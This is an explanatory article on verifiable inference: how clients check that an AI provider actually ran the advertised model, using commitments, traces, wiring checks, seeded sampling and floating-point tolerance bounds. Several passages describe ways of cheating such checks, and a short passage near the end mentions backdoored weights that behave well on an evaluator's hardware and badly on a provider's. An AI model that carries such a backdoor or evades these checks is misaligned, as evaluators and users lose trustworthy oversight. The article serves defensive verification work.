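# Checking a large model's outputs cheaply from a claimed trace of its computation

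## The verification problem and its basic terms

Verifiable inference is a set of methods for checking that a particular AI model produced a particular output, using much less computation than running the model again. Inference means running a trained model on an input. Most people reach large language models through an API, a paid interface to a company's servers. They send text, and the company runs the model and sends text back. The client picks a model by name and pays that model's price, but receives only text, which a cheaper model could have written.

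Such substitution appears to happen in practice. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the official service is unavailable. They found 17 of these services used in 187 academic papers and tested three closely. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82% correctly through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers. The team also ran a fingerprint test, which compares replies to chosen prompts with replies typical of known models. Of 24 endpoints (one model as sold by one service), 11 failed. Zhang and colleagues caution that a low score can have other causes, such as an unstable server, and that a fingerprint matching some other model supports the charge of substitution without proving it.

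A provider has obvious reasons to cheat by substituting a different model for the one it advertises. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of serving a 70-billion-parameter model in place of a 405-billion-parameter one, or a quantized copy, which stores the model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. The paper also mentions a more innocent reason for substitution, that the right model is busy and requests have to be rerouted. It treats the client's problem as a statistical test of whether $P_{actual}(y|x) = P_{spec}(y|x)$, meaning that the API's replies $y$ to prompts $x$ follow the same probabilities as the advertised model's. The text alone is weak evidence. Classifiers that earlier researchers had trained to tell different models apart were right about 98% of the time, but when Cai and colleagues used the same approach to tell quantized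 copies from their originals, accuracy fell to around 50%, about the same as guessing.

Collecting many replies makes a substituted model easier to detect. The audit in TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) scores 200 replies by how surprising each would be coming from the claimed model. When the provider sent one request in ten to a substitute, the audit caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. In one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the audit never caught it. The auditor needs the claimed model's weights and a GPU (the kind of chip that runs these models). The verdict covers the whole batch, so a client can't use it to check one particular reply.

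To make a single reply checkable, the provider has to supply more than text. The prover, usually the provider, runs the model and claims a result. The verifier, for example a client with a laptop, checks that claim with far less computation. The prover supplies evidence based on a trace, the record of intermediate values that it says its computation produced. A trace is a bit like the working a student writes beside a long division. A teacher can check one line without redoing the whole calculation, but a dishonest student can invent the working. Most of the difficulty in verification comes from the possibility that the prover has invented its trace in the same way.

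### Who wants such checks

Clients want what they paid for, and researchers among them also want reproducible results. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, describes a related problem for outside evaluators, who cannot confirm that the model they tested is the model the public gets. A provider could recognise audit questions by simple string matching and send only those to the genuine model. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, describe "fairwashing", in which a company shows auditors an unbiased model and gives users a biased one.

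Developers have their own reasons to want these checks. FAR.AI's page on the *AViD Workshop 2026* lists protection against insiders who tamper with a model during deployment. Anthropic, in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), adds protection against attackers who alter the text on its way to the user, and suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development.

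*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits verification into two parts. Inspectors must check that a state's declared uses of computing power follow the rules, which includes checking that models and outputs were produced as claimed. They must also check that the state has no undeclared uses, such as a hidden data center. Proofs of inference help only with declared uses. The paper also stresses confidentiality, since few states or companies would accept an inspection that reveals their models.

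### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all current large language models are transformers. A transformer reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Most of the work in a layer is computing matrix products, which means multiplying each vector by large tables of numbers, called weights, that are learned in training. Each number in the result is a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector.

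A stack of weighted sums would collapse into one big weighted sum, so each layer also has non-linear steps. Anchuri and colleagues write the rule for a single intermediate value, or activation, in a simple neural network as

$$a_j = \phi\Big(\sum_{i \in G_j} w_{ij}\, a_i\Big)$$

where $G_j$ is the set of values that feed into $a_j$, the $w_{ij}$ are weights and $\phi$ is the non-linear function. Say the inputs are 2 and −1 and the weights are 0.5 and 3. The sum is −2, and if $\phi$ replaces negative numbers with zero, the activation is 0. Anyone can check this step by hand. The trouble is how many steps there are. Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights Meta publishes, has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for every token, by Pogorelec's account.

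Information moves between tokens in a step called attention. For each token, the layer computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. A token's key and value do not change when later tokens arrive, so the server stores them in what is called the KV cache and reuses them for every new token.

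After the last layer the model has a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how evenly the probabilities are spread. If there were only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, their probabilities at $T = 1$ would be about 73% and 27%. The server draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next token, so an honest provider can return different replies to the same prompt. A verifier who only compares texts therefore learns little unless both sides use the same random numbers.

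A GPU takes less time per token to process the prompt than to generate the reply. A weight matrix with $d$ rows and $d$ columns holds $d^2$ weights. To multiply it by one token's vector, the GPU fetches all $d^2$ weights from memory and does $d^2$ multiplications. If $n$ tokens are ready at once, it does $nd^2$ multiplications but can fetch the weights just once. GPUs multiply much faster than they fetch, so processing tokens together takes far less time per token. This is possible when processing the prompt, or prefill, because all the tokens are there from the start. Generating the reply, or decoding, has to go one token at a time because each token depends on the one before it. Servers recover some of the lost efficiency by decoding replies for many users together.

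This matters for verification because the tokens in a finished reply are already known, so anyone checking the reply can re-run the model on all of it as if it were a prompt. The *API-TAIL* audit does this for 200 replies of up to 400 tokens in about eight minutes on one GPU.

### Commitments and proofs

A full trace is much too big for a client to download. What the client can receive is a commitment, a short string that fixes the data so that the prover cannot change it afterwards. The usual tool is a hash function, such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Nobody knows how to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. Suppose Alice wants to prove in December that she predicted an election correctly in June. In June she publishes the hash of a file with her prediction, and in December she publishes the file. Anyone can hash it and compare. (If the prediction is short,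 she should add some random characters, or people could hash the likely predictions and find hers.)

A provider can commit to a model's weights in the same way, so that every later claim refers to one published string. Somebody still has to check whether these are the weights an evaluator tested, or those of the model named on the bill, because the string does not establish either.

With a plain hash, Alice has to reveal the whole file. A Merkle tree lets a prover reveal one value at a time. With eight values, the prover hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs to get four hashes, then two, then one. This last hash, called the root, is the commitment. To reveal the third value, the prover sends it with three hashes, which cover value 4, values 1–2 and values 5–8. The verifier hashes the third value, combines the result with each of the three hashes in turn, and checks that the final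 hash matches the root. Doubling the number of values adds only one hash to the proof, so for a billion values the prover sends about 30 hashes, under a kilobyte in total.

Commitments stop a prover from changing its claim, but the claim can still be false. Proofs address this problem, and cryptographers judge them by a few properties that a well-known puzzle illustrates. Bob is colour-blind and holds two balls that look the same to him. Alice says they have different colours. Bob puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, shows them again and asks Alice whether he swapped them.

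If the balls differ, Alice always answers correctly. The proof is therefore complete, meaning that the verifier accepts an honest prover, always or with a stated probability. If the balls are identical, Alice can only guess, and she is right half the time. The soundness error, which is the largest probability that the verifier accepts a false claim, is therefore one-half for a single round. Twenty rounds reduce it to about one in a million. Bob never learns which ball is red. The proof is zero-knowledge because it reveals nothing except that the claim is true.

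For a language model, zero knowledge mostly means that the proof reveals nothing about the weights. Not every system has this property. Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol discloses information about the model, because the prover reveals parts of the trace.

How small the soundness error needs to be depends on the situation. A check that misses 90% of false replies is almost useless to a doctor relying on a single answer. But if a provider cheats on 100 replies and each is checked independently, the chance that none is caught is only about 1 in 38,000. If the penalty for getting caught is large enough, this might be sufficient to deter cheating.

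### Four meanings of "within bounds"

A proof is only as good as the claim it proves, and "the output is within bounds" can stand for four different claims.

*Exactness* means that the output equals that of an exactly defined function. The prover and the verifier agree beforehand on a version of the model in which every step, including rounding and random draws, has one right answer. For example, if a step multiplies seven by six, a prover who reports anything other than 42 has made a false claim.

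An output is within *tolerance* if it lies within rounding distance of a reference value. Two GPUs that run the same computation correctly can produce results that differ in the last digits because they add numbers in a different order, so the verifier accepts a small range around each reference value. For example, it might accept 0.3127 when the reference value is 0.3125.

A *proximity* claim is that less than a stated fraction of the computation is wrong. This is the natural claim for a verifier who checks a few random steps. If 1% of the steps are wrong, 300 random checks miss all of them about 5% of the time, but they nearly always miss an error rate of one step in a million. One wrong step at the very end is enough to change the answer. Anchuri and colleagues place their main protocol in this family and contrast it with cryptographic proofs that check every step.

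*Membership.* The output belongs to a permitted set, such as "texts that this classifier scores as safe".

Exactness, tolerance and proximity are about how the provider computed the output. Membership is about what the output is, whichever model wrote it.

The difference shows when a provider cheats, for example by serving a quantized copy of the promised model. Exactness rules this out if the agreed function is the original model. Tolerance rules it out only if the accepted range is narrower than the errors quantization introduces. Whether proximity rules it out depends on how far off a step must be to count as wrong, because quantization shifts almost every value slightly. Membership does not rule it out, since a safe reply from a quantized model is still safe. If the provider instead runs the right model and changes one word afterwards, a proximity check could easily miss the change.

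Conversely, if the promised model, run without error, writes instructions for making a nerve agent, the reply passes every test of how the provider computed it but should fail the membership test. Checking for fraud and checking for dangerous outputs therefore require different proofs, and a user may need both.

### What a check costs

Whether a method is practical depends on four things. The first is the prover's extra work, measured by the overhead factor, which is the GPU time spent producing the proof divided by the GPU time of ordinary inference for the same tokens. The second is the verifier's work, which must be far less than the work of running the model for the method to be useful. The third is the size of the proof, because someone has to send and store it. The fourth is any one-time setup, typically to commit to the weights.

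Pogorelec reports that FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and academic partners, has a prover overhead of about 72 to 94 times, takes 17 seconds to check a proof on an ordinary processor, produces an 18.78-megabyte proof for a request of 1,024 tokens, and needs 39 minutes of setup. The setup covers roughly 16 million requests, so it adds less than a millisecond to each, but the prover's overhead recurs with every request.

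A method that does well on one of these measures may do worse on another or support a weaker claim. Anchuri and colleagues cut the prover's time from minutes, with earlier cryptographic proofs, to milliseconds. However, their proofs are somewhat larger and give the verifier evidence of approximate correctness rather than the proof of every step that earlier systems gave.

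## What a trace must contain

The work needed for a check depends first on how much the prover has to record. A trace with gaps takes little work to make, but each gap could let a false claim pass every check. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes the necessary contents in unusual detail. Song is an independent researcher, and the design is separate from Anthropic's FlashProve despite the name. It is for companies that sell replies through an API and keep their weights secret.

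In this design, the provider claims to hold a trace that fits a published commitment, `model_id`, and generated this reply to this request. It doesn't matter which GPU computed the trace or when, because making a valid trace afterwards takes at least as much computing as honest inference. The public part of the claim consists of the request, the reply, the usage counts on the bill, `model_id` and two nonces (random strings used once). The provider keeps the rest private, including hidden instructions, hidden reasoning and the intermediate values. It must commit to all of this before it learns which parts the proof will check.

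### The model and its input

If the prover does not commit to the weights, it can run a small model instead and hand over a flawless trace of that computation. The commitment must also fix the number format, because the same bits can stand for different numbers. The byte 01000000 is 64 as a whole number and 2 in one common 8-bit floating-point format. Song therefore commits to the weights exactly as the server stores them and to the rules for reading them.

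Number formats also give the prover a subtler way to cheat. Proof systems work with whole numbers, so the prover multiplies each row of weights by a scale and rounds. Weights of 0.731 and 0.268 become 731 and 268 with a scale of 1,000, but 7 and 3 with a scale of 10. The prover can therefore secretly quantize the model by choosing a small scale. Song prevents this by requiring the largest power-of-two scale that keeps every number in the row below $2^{22}$, about four million.

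The commitment must also cover the model's layout, meaning which operators run, in what order, and with which weights. Otherwise the prover could take a 64-layer model, run only 32 of its layers, and submit a correct trace of those 32. It could also use genuine weights in the wrong place, such as a matrix from layer 5 in layer 40, because a transformer's layers usually have matrices of the same shape. Song prevents this with a committed table that gives the position of every block of weights.

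Constants outside the weights matter for the same reason. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proves every step of an integer model, in which lookup tables replace functions such as the exponential in softmax. A server that supplied its own tables could change the function without changing any weights. The client must therefore get a digest of the tables from a public registry, never from the server.

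Most providers also put hidden instructions, called a system prompt, in front of the user's text. If the prover only has to account for the user's text, it can add "answer in one sentence" to save money, or drop the first half of a long conversation, and still produce a correct trace. Song puts the hidden instructions inside `model_id`. They stay secret, but the provider can't change them without publishing a new `model_id`. Solberg requires the client to receive the whole sequence of tokens and to reject any proof that covers a hidden prefix.

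The conversion from text to tokens also needs a fixed rule, because a prover who could split the same text in different ways could choose among several replies. In a multi-turn conversation, the provider could also rewrite earlier turns. Song links each turn to the previous one with a hash that covers the visible messages and any hidden reasoning the model carries over.

### Wiring

Once the weights, layout and input are fixed, the prover records each operator's inputs and outputs so that anyone can check an operator by redoing it. Without these values, a checker would have nothing to compare between the prompt and the reply, and the prover could simply assert the final result. Each output must also be the same value that the next operator takes in, a requirement known as wiring, because the whole computation can be wrong even if every operator is correct.

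A network with two layers is enough to show why. The input is (1, 2). Layer 1 computes two weighted sums, with weights (2, −1) and (1, 1), and replaces negative results with zero. The sums are 2·1 − 1·2 = 0 and 1·1 + 1·2 = 3, so the layer's output is (0, 3). Layer 2 computes a single weighted sum with weights (4, 2), which gives 4·0 + 2·3 = 6. The correct answer is 6, but a dishonest prover wants to claim 10. It submits this trace:

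| Layer | Recorded input | Recorded output | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (0, 3) | Correct |
| 2 | (1, 3) | 10 | Correct, since 4·1 + 2·3 = 10 |

Both layers pass their checks, but the answer is wrong because (0, 3) changed to (1, 3) between the layers. Checking each layer on its own doesn't cover that step.

To fix this, the trace should record the middle vector only once, as both the output of layer 1 and the input of layer 2. If the entry is (0, 3), layer 2 must produce 6, so the claimed output of 10 fails the check. If the entry is (1, 3), the check of layer 1 fails. The prover can still lie, but a false output now requires an error within at least one layer, where a check can find it.

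If a system proves each layer separately, as *NANOZK* does, the verifier must also confirm that each layer's input is the previous layer's output. Without that check, 64 valid proofs for 64 layers establish little about the whole computation.

Song applies the single-entry rule to a full transformer. Every tensor (a block of numbers, such as a vector or matrix) that passes between steps becomes an *object*, which the prover writes once and cannot change. The objects include:

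- the inputs to every matrix product and attention step, in the format the GPU actually used
- the outputs of each step
- the residual stream, which is the running vector for each token to which every layer adds its results
- new keys and values
- the final vector for each token, from which the model computes its scores for the next token

Each object has an address that follows from its position in the text and its place in the layout. The objects are the leaves of a Merkle tree, whose root is the commitment to the trace. If the output of step $A$ feeds step $B$, the rules for addresses guarantee that

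$$\text{Addr}(\text{input of } B) = \text{Addr}(\text{output of } A)$$

so checks of $A$ and $B$ open the same leaf, and the prover has no say in where an input comes from. No format conversion may happen between the two steps. Any rounding belongs to the step that produced the value, which leaves no unchecked spot in which to hide a cheap 4-bit conversion.

A leaf also has to commit to the complete value. In an earlier version, Song used short algebraic digests. An enormous number of different tensors share each digest, so a consistent trace exists for practically any set of digests, whether or not the prover ran the model. For the same reason, the claim is that the provider *holds* a trace, not merely that one exists.

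The trace also needs a single fixed entry, or leaf, for each key and value, so that every later token uses the same one. For example, tokens 900 and 901 both attend to the key that the model computed for token 50. If the trace has no fixed entry for that key, the prover can use the correct key for one token and a coarser copy for the next, or start ignoring old tokens to save computation.

The object table leaves out the model's scores for the next token (logits). In Qwen3-0.6B, the small model Song used for many of the tests, the final vector for a token has 1,024 numbers, while the list of scores has 151,936, one for each token in the vocabulary. The prover commits only to the 1,024 numbers. When the proof covers the choice of a token, it recomputes the scores from those numbers and the committed weights. This saves a lot of space and leaves the prover no separate set of scores to falsify.

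### Choosing and ending the reply

A prover can compute every matrix product correctly and still control the reply through the random draws. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 73% and 27%, and the prover picks the first if a random number between 0 and 1 is below 0.73. If the prover can choose that number, it can choose the token. Over hundreds of tokens, it could steer the reply towards a shorter answer, or one it prefers, and still pass every arithmetic check. The trace therefore has to follow a committed sampling rule with a seed that the prover did not choose.

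Solberg computes the seed as

$$r = \text{SHA-256}\big(\text{"seed"},\ n_c,\ C_W,\ \text{SHA-256}(x),\ \text{policy}\big)$$

where $n_c$ is the client's nonce, $C_W$ is the commitment to the weights, $x$ is the prompt and the policy consists of the temperature, the maximum length and the stop tokens. Once the client has sent its request, everything in the formula is fixed. The server has one move left, which is to refuse to answer until the client comes back with a nonce whose seed it prefers. Clients can guard against this by counting refusals.

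Song also mixes in a server nonce. Without it, a client could send the same nonce repeatedly and learn about the model's secret scores from the replies. But a server could try several of its own nonces and keep whichever reply suits the provider, which Song lists among the things the design does not prevent. Each try takes computation, so this doesn't save the provider money, but it weakens any claim that the reply was a fair draw. According to Solberg, Anthropic's FlashProve does not check sampling. By default it checks one token per proof, which must be the model's highest-scoring token.

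Without a stopping rule, a provider could cut "Take two tablets, but never with alcohol" down to "Take two tablets" and still prove that every token was generated correctly. Solberg requires a reply to end at its first stop token or, if there is none, at the maximum length. FlashProve has no such requirement and would accept the shortened reply. Empty replies need a separate rule because they contain no incorrect tokens. Song permits one only if the token budget is zero, a filter blocked the request under a published policy, or the client cancelled.

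Lastly, a provider could generate one good answer to a common question and sell it, with its valid proof, to many clients. To prevent this, each client can add a fresh nonce to its request and require the proof to match it. Song asks for a nonce of at least 128 random bits. In Solberg's system, a server may replay an old proof. The client loses nothing, because at temperature zero the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

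### How large the trace is

Song records the following number of values per token and layer:

$$4d + d_{ff} + 2(n_q + n_{kv})\,d_h$$

Here $d$ is the length of the residual vector, $d_{ff}$ is the width of the layer's feed-forward part (the large matrix products that follow attention), $n_q$ and $n_{kv}$ are the numbers of query heads and key-value heads (parallel copies of attention), and $d_h$ is the length of each head's vectors. For Qwen3-0.6B this is 4·1,024 + 3,072 + 2·(16 + 8)·128 = 13,312 values per layer. With 28 layers and two bytes per value, the trace should take about 0.75 megabytes per token. The actual recordings took 0.82 megabytes. A 10,000-token conversation would therefore leave about eight gigabytes of trace, even though this model is tiny by current standards.

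A system that proves every step needs far more, because it also has to account for each rounding and each attention weight. Solberg puts the trace for running 16,384 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B (about 32 billion parameters) at about $6 \times 10^{11}$ committed field elements, or nearly 37 million per token. Each element is a whole number modulo a fixed prime of about two billion and fits into four bytes, so the whole trace would take up about 2.4 terabytes.

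More than half of this comes from attention. Each token attends to itself and to all earlier tokens, which makes about 134 million pairs. The model has 64 layers with 40 query heads each, and the prover commits to one attention weight for each pair in each head, or about $3.4 \times 10^{11}$ in total. The number of weights grows with the square of the conversation's length, so doubling the length quadruples it.

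Some designs commit to much less. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) puts only the residual stream of each layer under a single root. For a model the size of Qwen2.5-32B, that would be 64 vectors of 5,120 numbers per token, or about 330,000 numbers, roughly 1% of what Solberg's prover commits to. After the prover fixes the root, the verifier selects some layers, and the prover opens values there for the verifier to recompute.

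In this design, the commitment alone guarantees very little. A prover who ran a model that needs less compute can commit to that model's residual stream, and every opening will match the root. Baser and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that the commitment checks "do not establish provenance". The protection comes from the verifier recomputing selected values, so it covers only those values, and they state that the method "does not prove full inference correctness". Leaving out the values inside a layer also makes each check coarser, because the verifier has to redo a longer stretch of computation between recorded values, and the permitted floating-point rounding error grows over that stretch.

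### Storing values or recomputing them

A prover can leave a value out of the trace if the committed values determine it. The scores for the next token are one example. Another is the raw match between a query and a key, which Solberg's prover never commits to because both vectors are already in the trace. If the committed values allow more than one possibility for an omitted value, the prover can choose among them, and a check may no longer catch a false choice.

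A prover can also commit to a value without keeping it. Solberg's full trace is too large for the memory of either the GPU or the host computer, so the prover computes the trace one layer at a time, commits to each layer's part and then discards it. It keeps only the residual stream, which is about 5.4 billion numbers in the 16,384-token example, or less than 1% of the trace. Later it goes through the layers in reverse order and rebuilds each part from the stored residual stream, so it computes everything at least twice.

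This works because the model uses only whole numbers, so the second computation gives exactly the values the prover committed to. Floating-point servers can't rely on this, because a re-run with a different batch of users may change the last digits and, where two tokens are nearly tied, may favour a different token from the one the client received. Song therefore copies the values out of the GPU while the server is answering, which takes storage and slows the server down. Storing repeated parts only once cut the volume by a factor of 10.5 in a 20-turn conversation that resent its history each time.

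### Why a chain of thought is not a trace

A trace must contain the numbers a model computed to produce its tokens. A chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, but it contains only tokens, so it can't serve as a trace. A verifier can check a matrix product by recomputing it and comparing the result, but it has no way to compute the next sentence of an argument from the previous one. A smaller model could also have written the same text, or the provider could have edited it afterwards.

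A trace has to cover the model's chain of thought as well as the visible text. In one of Song's tests, the sequence had 11 tokens of hidden instructions, 15 tokens from the user, 116 tokens of hidden reasoning and a visible answer of 10 tokens. The trace covered all 152, because the answer depends on the reasoning as much as on the question. If the trace covered only the visible text, the provider could have a cheaper model do the reasoning and use the promised model only for the last 10 tokens.

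Even a complete trace establishes only that the committed model wrote the reasoning, which may still be wrong or have little to do with how the model arrived at its answer. Song also excludes the case in which the model itself reasons less than it could, since the trace of such a reply is still correct. If a second model writes summaries of the hidden reasoning, the claim doesn't cover them unless the provider commits to that model too.

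### Committed weights and evaluated weights

A commitment fixes the weights without identifying them, so somebody still has to establish that they are the ones a safety institute tested.

This is straightforward with open weights. In Solberg's system, anyone can recompute the commitment from the public files, so the registry that publishes it needs no special trust. The public can't do this with closed weights, but the institute could require a proof with every reply during its tests and then publish the commitment that those proofs used. The provider would have to keep to that commitment afterwards. This may be awkward in Song's design, where `model_id` also covers the hidden instructions. Each change to the instructions produces a new `model_id`, and the public may be unable to tell this from a change of weights because both have the same outward form.

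Conversion is another source of mismatch. Solberg derives the integer model from Qwen's original 16-bit weights, but the proof covers only the integer model. On a standard set of Wikipedia articles, the two versions differ on the most likely next token at about one position in seven. A safety test of the original is therefore only indirect evidence about the integer version, which the institute would do better to test directly.

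Testing the right weights may not be enough. Song cites recent work in which an attacker prepares weights so that harmless rounding differences between two kinds of hardware or software lead to different outputs. Such a model could behave well on the institute's machines and badly on the provider's, even though the weights are the same and the proof is valid in both places. Song treats such backdoors as outside the scope of verifiable inference.

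A commitment also doesn't guarantee that the weights are useful. *Hollow-LLM*, a 2026 paper discussed by Song, showed that a provider with secret weights can fill a nominally huge model with zeros or other weights that make most of the computation trivial. Every reply still comes from the committed weights, but the model is effectively much smaller than its advertised parameter count.

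## Which outputs count as correct

A verifier checks an operator by redoing it with the committed weights and comparing the result with the recorded trace. Redoing a matrix product on another GPU often gives slightly different numbers, even when both sides followed the rules. Requiring identical numbers would therefore fail honest providers, but accepting small differences requires choosing a limit, and a dishonest provider can exploit whatever deviation that limit allows. Engineers have tried three solutions: accepting a range of values around each result, making GPUs produce the same digits every time, and replacing the model with a version that uses only whole numbers.

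### Why honest results differ

GPUs do most of a model's arithmetic in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation that keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose it kept three decimal digits. Adding 1000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1000, because each addition produces 1004, which rounds back to 1000. Adding the two fours first gives 1008, which rounds to 1010. Both totals follow the rules of floating-point addition. Thinking Machines Lab, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

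A matrix product contains thousands of such sums, and the order of addition depends on the kernel, the GPU program that carries out the operation. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a row of four numbers. If the row is alone, the kernel splits it between two of the GPU's processors, which compute $(a+b)+(c+d)$. If there are four rows, the kernel can keep the processors busy without splitting any row, so a single processor adds the first row as $((a+b)+c)+d$. The first row's total can therefore depend on whether three other rows arrived with it, and on a commercial server those rows belong to other users.

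Services can return different replies to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where the server always picks the highest-scoring token. According to Thinking Machines Lab, the main reason is that the batch size, the number of requests the server processes together, changes with traffic. When the lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times, the results were identical every time, which is evidence against the more common explanation that a GPU's parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order.

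Running the same program twice on the same input does not always give the same results. In the experiments of *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026), two such runs using an attention kernel from Nvidia's cuDNN library matched exactly at only 30% of positions. Switching to other kernels fixed the problem without slowing the model down.

Servers also vary how they process a single request. For example, they can split a long prompt into chunks or reuse keys and values from an earlier request that began with the same text. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the effect of such choices in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source inference servers. Their comparison of decoding with prefill matters most for verification, because the provider generates a reply one token at a time (decoding), while a verifier would like to process the finished reply all at once (prefill). With Llama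 3.1-8B on a single type of GPU and vLLM's default settings, the two methods gave identical scores in only 53 of 384 comparisons.

Changing the hardware or software adds further differences. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that major updates to a kernel library shifted the model's internal vectors by 1–5%. To get identical results, the experimenters had to keep the same GPU model, software versions, number format and number of GPUs sharing each matrix product.

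### How one token changes the rest

A difference in the last digit usually has no visible effect until the server picks a token. At temperature zero, if the two best scores are 14.2031 and 14.2030, an error of 0.0002 can reverse their order and so change the token. With sampling, suppose a token has a probability of 73.0% on the provider's GPU and 73.1% on the verifier's, and both use the same random number. They pick different tokens if that number falls between 0.730 and 0.731, which happens about once in a thousand draws. With errors of that size at every step, about 63% of 1,000-token replies would contain at least one such change.

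The two replies diverge from that point on because the new token's key and value enter the KV cache, and every later token attends to them. Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. The model produced 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. The first 102 tokens were the same in all 1,000 replies. At the 103rd token, 992 replies continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace, and the other 8 with "New York City".

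It is therefore better for a verifier to run the model on the provider's tokens and compare the numbers at each position. A flipped token at position 103 then doesn't affect the comparison at position 104. The verifier still needs to know how closely the numbers should match.

### Tolerance regions

Yao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *TAO*, answer this question separately for every operator. They define a tolerance region around each operator's output in two ways, one from the rules of floating-point arithmetic and one from measurements on real GPUs. (TAO uses these regions to settle disputes between parties who have both run the model.)

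The first method starts from a property of standard floating-point arithmetic. Each addition, subtraction, multiplication or division returns the exact result times $(1+\delta)$, where $|\delta|$ is at most $u$, the unit roundoff. In FP32, the common 32-bit format, $u = 2^{-24}$, or about $6 \times 10^{-8}$. A computer that adds three numbers from left to right therefore gets

$$\hat s = \big((x_1 + x_2)(1+\delta_1) + x_3\big)(1+\delta_2)$$

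Multiplying this out shows that $x_1$ and $x_2$ each pick up two factors of the form $(1+\delta)$, while $x_3$ picks up one. In a sum of $n$ numbers, no term picks up more than $k = n-1$ factors, since there are only $n-1$ additions. The product of $k$ such factors can differ from 1 by at most

$$\gamma_k = \frac{ku}{1-ku}$$

The numerator allows an error of $u$ for each factor, and the denominator covers the compounding of errors on top of errors. In the worst case, every term is off by this proportion and all the errors point the same way, so

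$$|\hat s - s| \le \gamma_k \sum_i |x_i|$$

This bound holds for every order of addition, because no term goes through more than $n-1$ additions in any order. A verifier can use it without knowing which kernel the provider ran.

For 4,096 terms in FP32, $\gamma_k$ is about $2.4 \times 10^{-4}$. But real rounding errors go up about as often as down, and most of them cancel. If they are independent and average zero, the total error grows like the distance covered in a random walk, with the square root of the number of steps. Yao and colleagues therefore also use a probabilistic bound, in which

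$$\tilde\gamma_k = \exp\!\Big(4u\sqrt{k} + \frac{ku^2}{1-u}\Big) - 1 \approx 4u\sqrt{k}$$

takes the place of $\gamma_k$. It holds with a probability of at least 99.93%. For 4,096 terms it comes to about $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$, which is 16 times smaller.

If each of the 4,096 terms has a magnitude of about 1 and a random sign, the sum will typically have a magnitude of around 64. Under the worst-case bound, any result within 1.0 of the exact sum counts as correct, while the probabilistic bound narrows that margin to about 0.06.

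However, the probabilistic guarantee applies to each sum separately. In a vector of 4,096 sums, it allows up to about three honestly computed values to fall outside the region, and a check that rejects the whole vector over a single outlier would then reject an honest prover. This is unlikely in practice because measured errors are much smaller than either bound.

#### Carrying the bound through softmax

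Operators such as softmax consist of several steps, and an error in one step affects the next. The usual way to compute softmax is to subtract the largest score $m$ from every score, take exponentials, add them up and divide:

$$z_i = x_i - m,\quad e_i = \exp(z_i),\quad S = \sum_j e_j,\quad y_i = e_i/S$$

At each step, Yao and colleagues add two quantities: the error carried over from earlier steps, multiplied by how sensitive the step is to its input, and the fresh rounding error of the step itself. This gives

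$$\varepsilon_{z_i} \le u(|x_i| + |m|), \qquad \varepsilon_{e_i} \le e_i\,\varepsilon_{z_i} + 2u\,e_i$$

$$\varepsilon_S \le \gamma \sum_j e_j + (1+\gamma)\sum_j \varepsilon_{e_j}$$

$$\varepsilon_{y_i} \le \frac{\varepsilon_{e_i}}{S} + \frac{e_i\,\varepsilon_S}{S^2} + u\,y_i$$

where $\gamma$ is the worst-case or the probabilistic factor for the sum. The $2u$ is an allowance for the GPU's exponential function, which is slightly less accurate than its addition.

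Suppose two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, and the worst-case factor applies. After subtracting the maximum, the scores are 0 and −1, with errors of up to $4u$ and $3u$. The exponentials are 1 and 0.368, with errors of up to $6u$ and $1.8u$. Their sum is 1.368, with an error of up to $9.2u$. The first token's probability is therefore 0.731, with an error of up to about $10u$, or $6 \times 10^{-7}$.

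The general formula overstates the error even in this small example. Subtracting 2 from 2 gives exactly 0 on any computer, but the formula allows an error of $4u$ there, which carries into the later steps.

#### Why the bounds stop at each operator

A bound extended in the same way through every operator to the final output could become very loose. The models that Yao and colleagues tested have between 1,000 and 5,000 operators, and a worst-case bound has to assume at each one that the previous errors combined as badly as possible. If each of 64 layers could double the error, an initial error of $10^{-7}$ would grow to more than $10^{12}$, and any output would fall within the accepted region.

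TAO therefore takes an operator's recorded inputs as given and checks only whether its output lies within the region for those inputs. This is another reason the trace has to contain the values between operators and the wiring has to be right. It also means a dishonest prover could shift every operator's output slightly, always staying within bounds, in the hope that the shifts add up to a different answer.

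#### Thresholds from measurement

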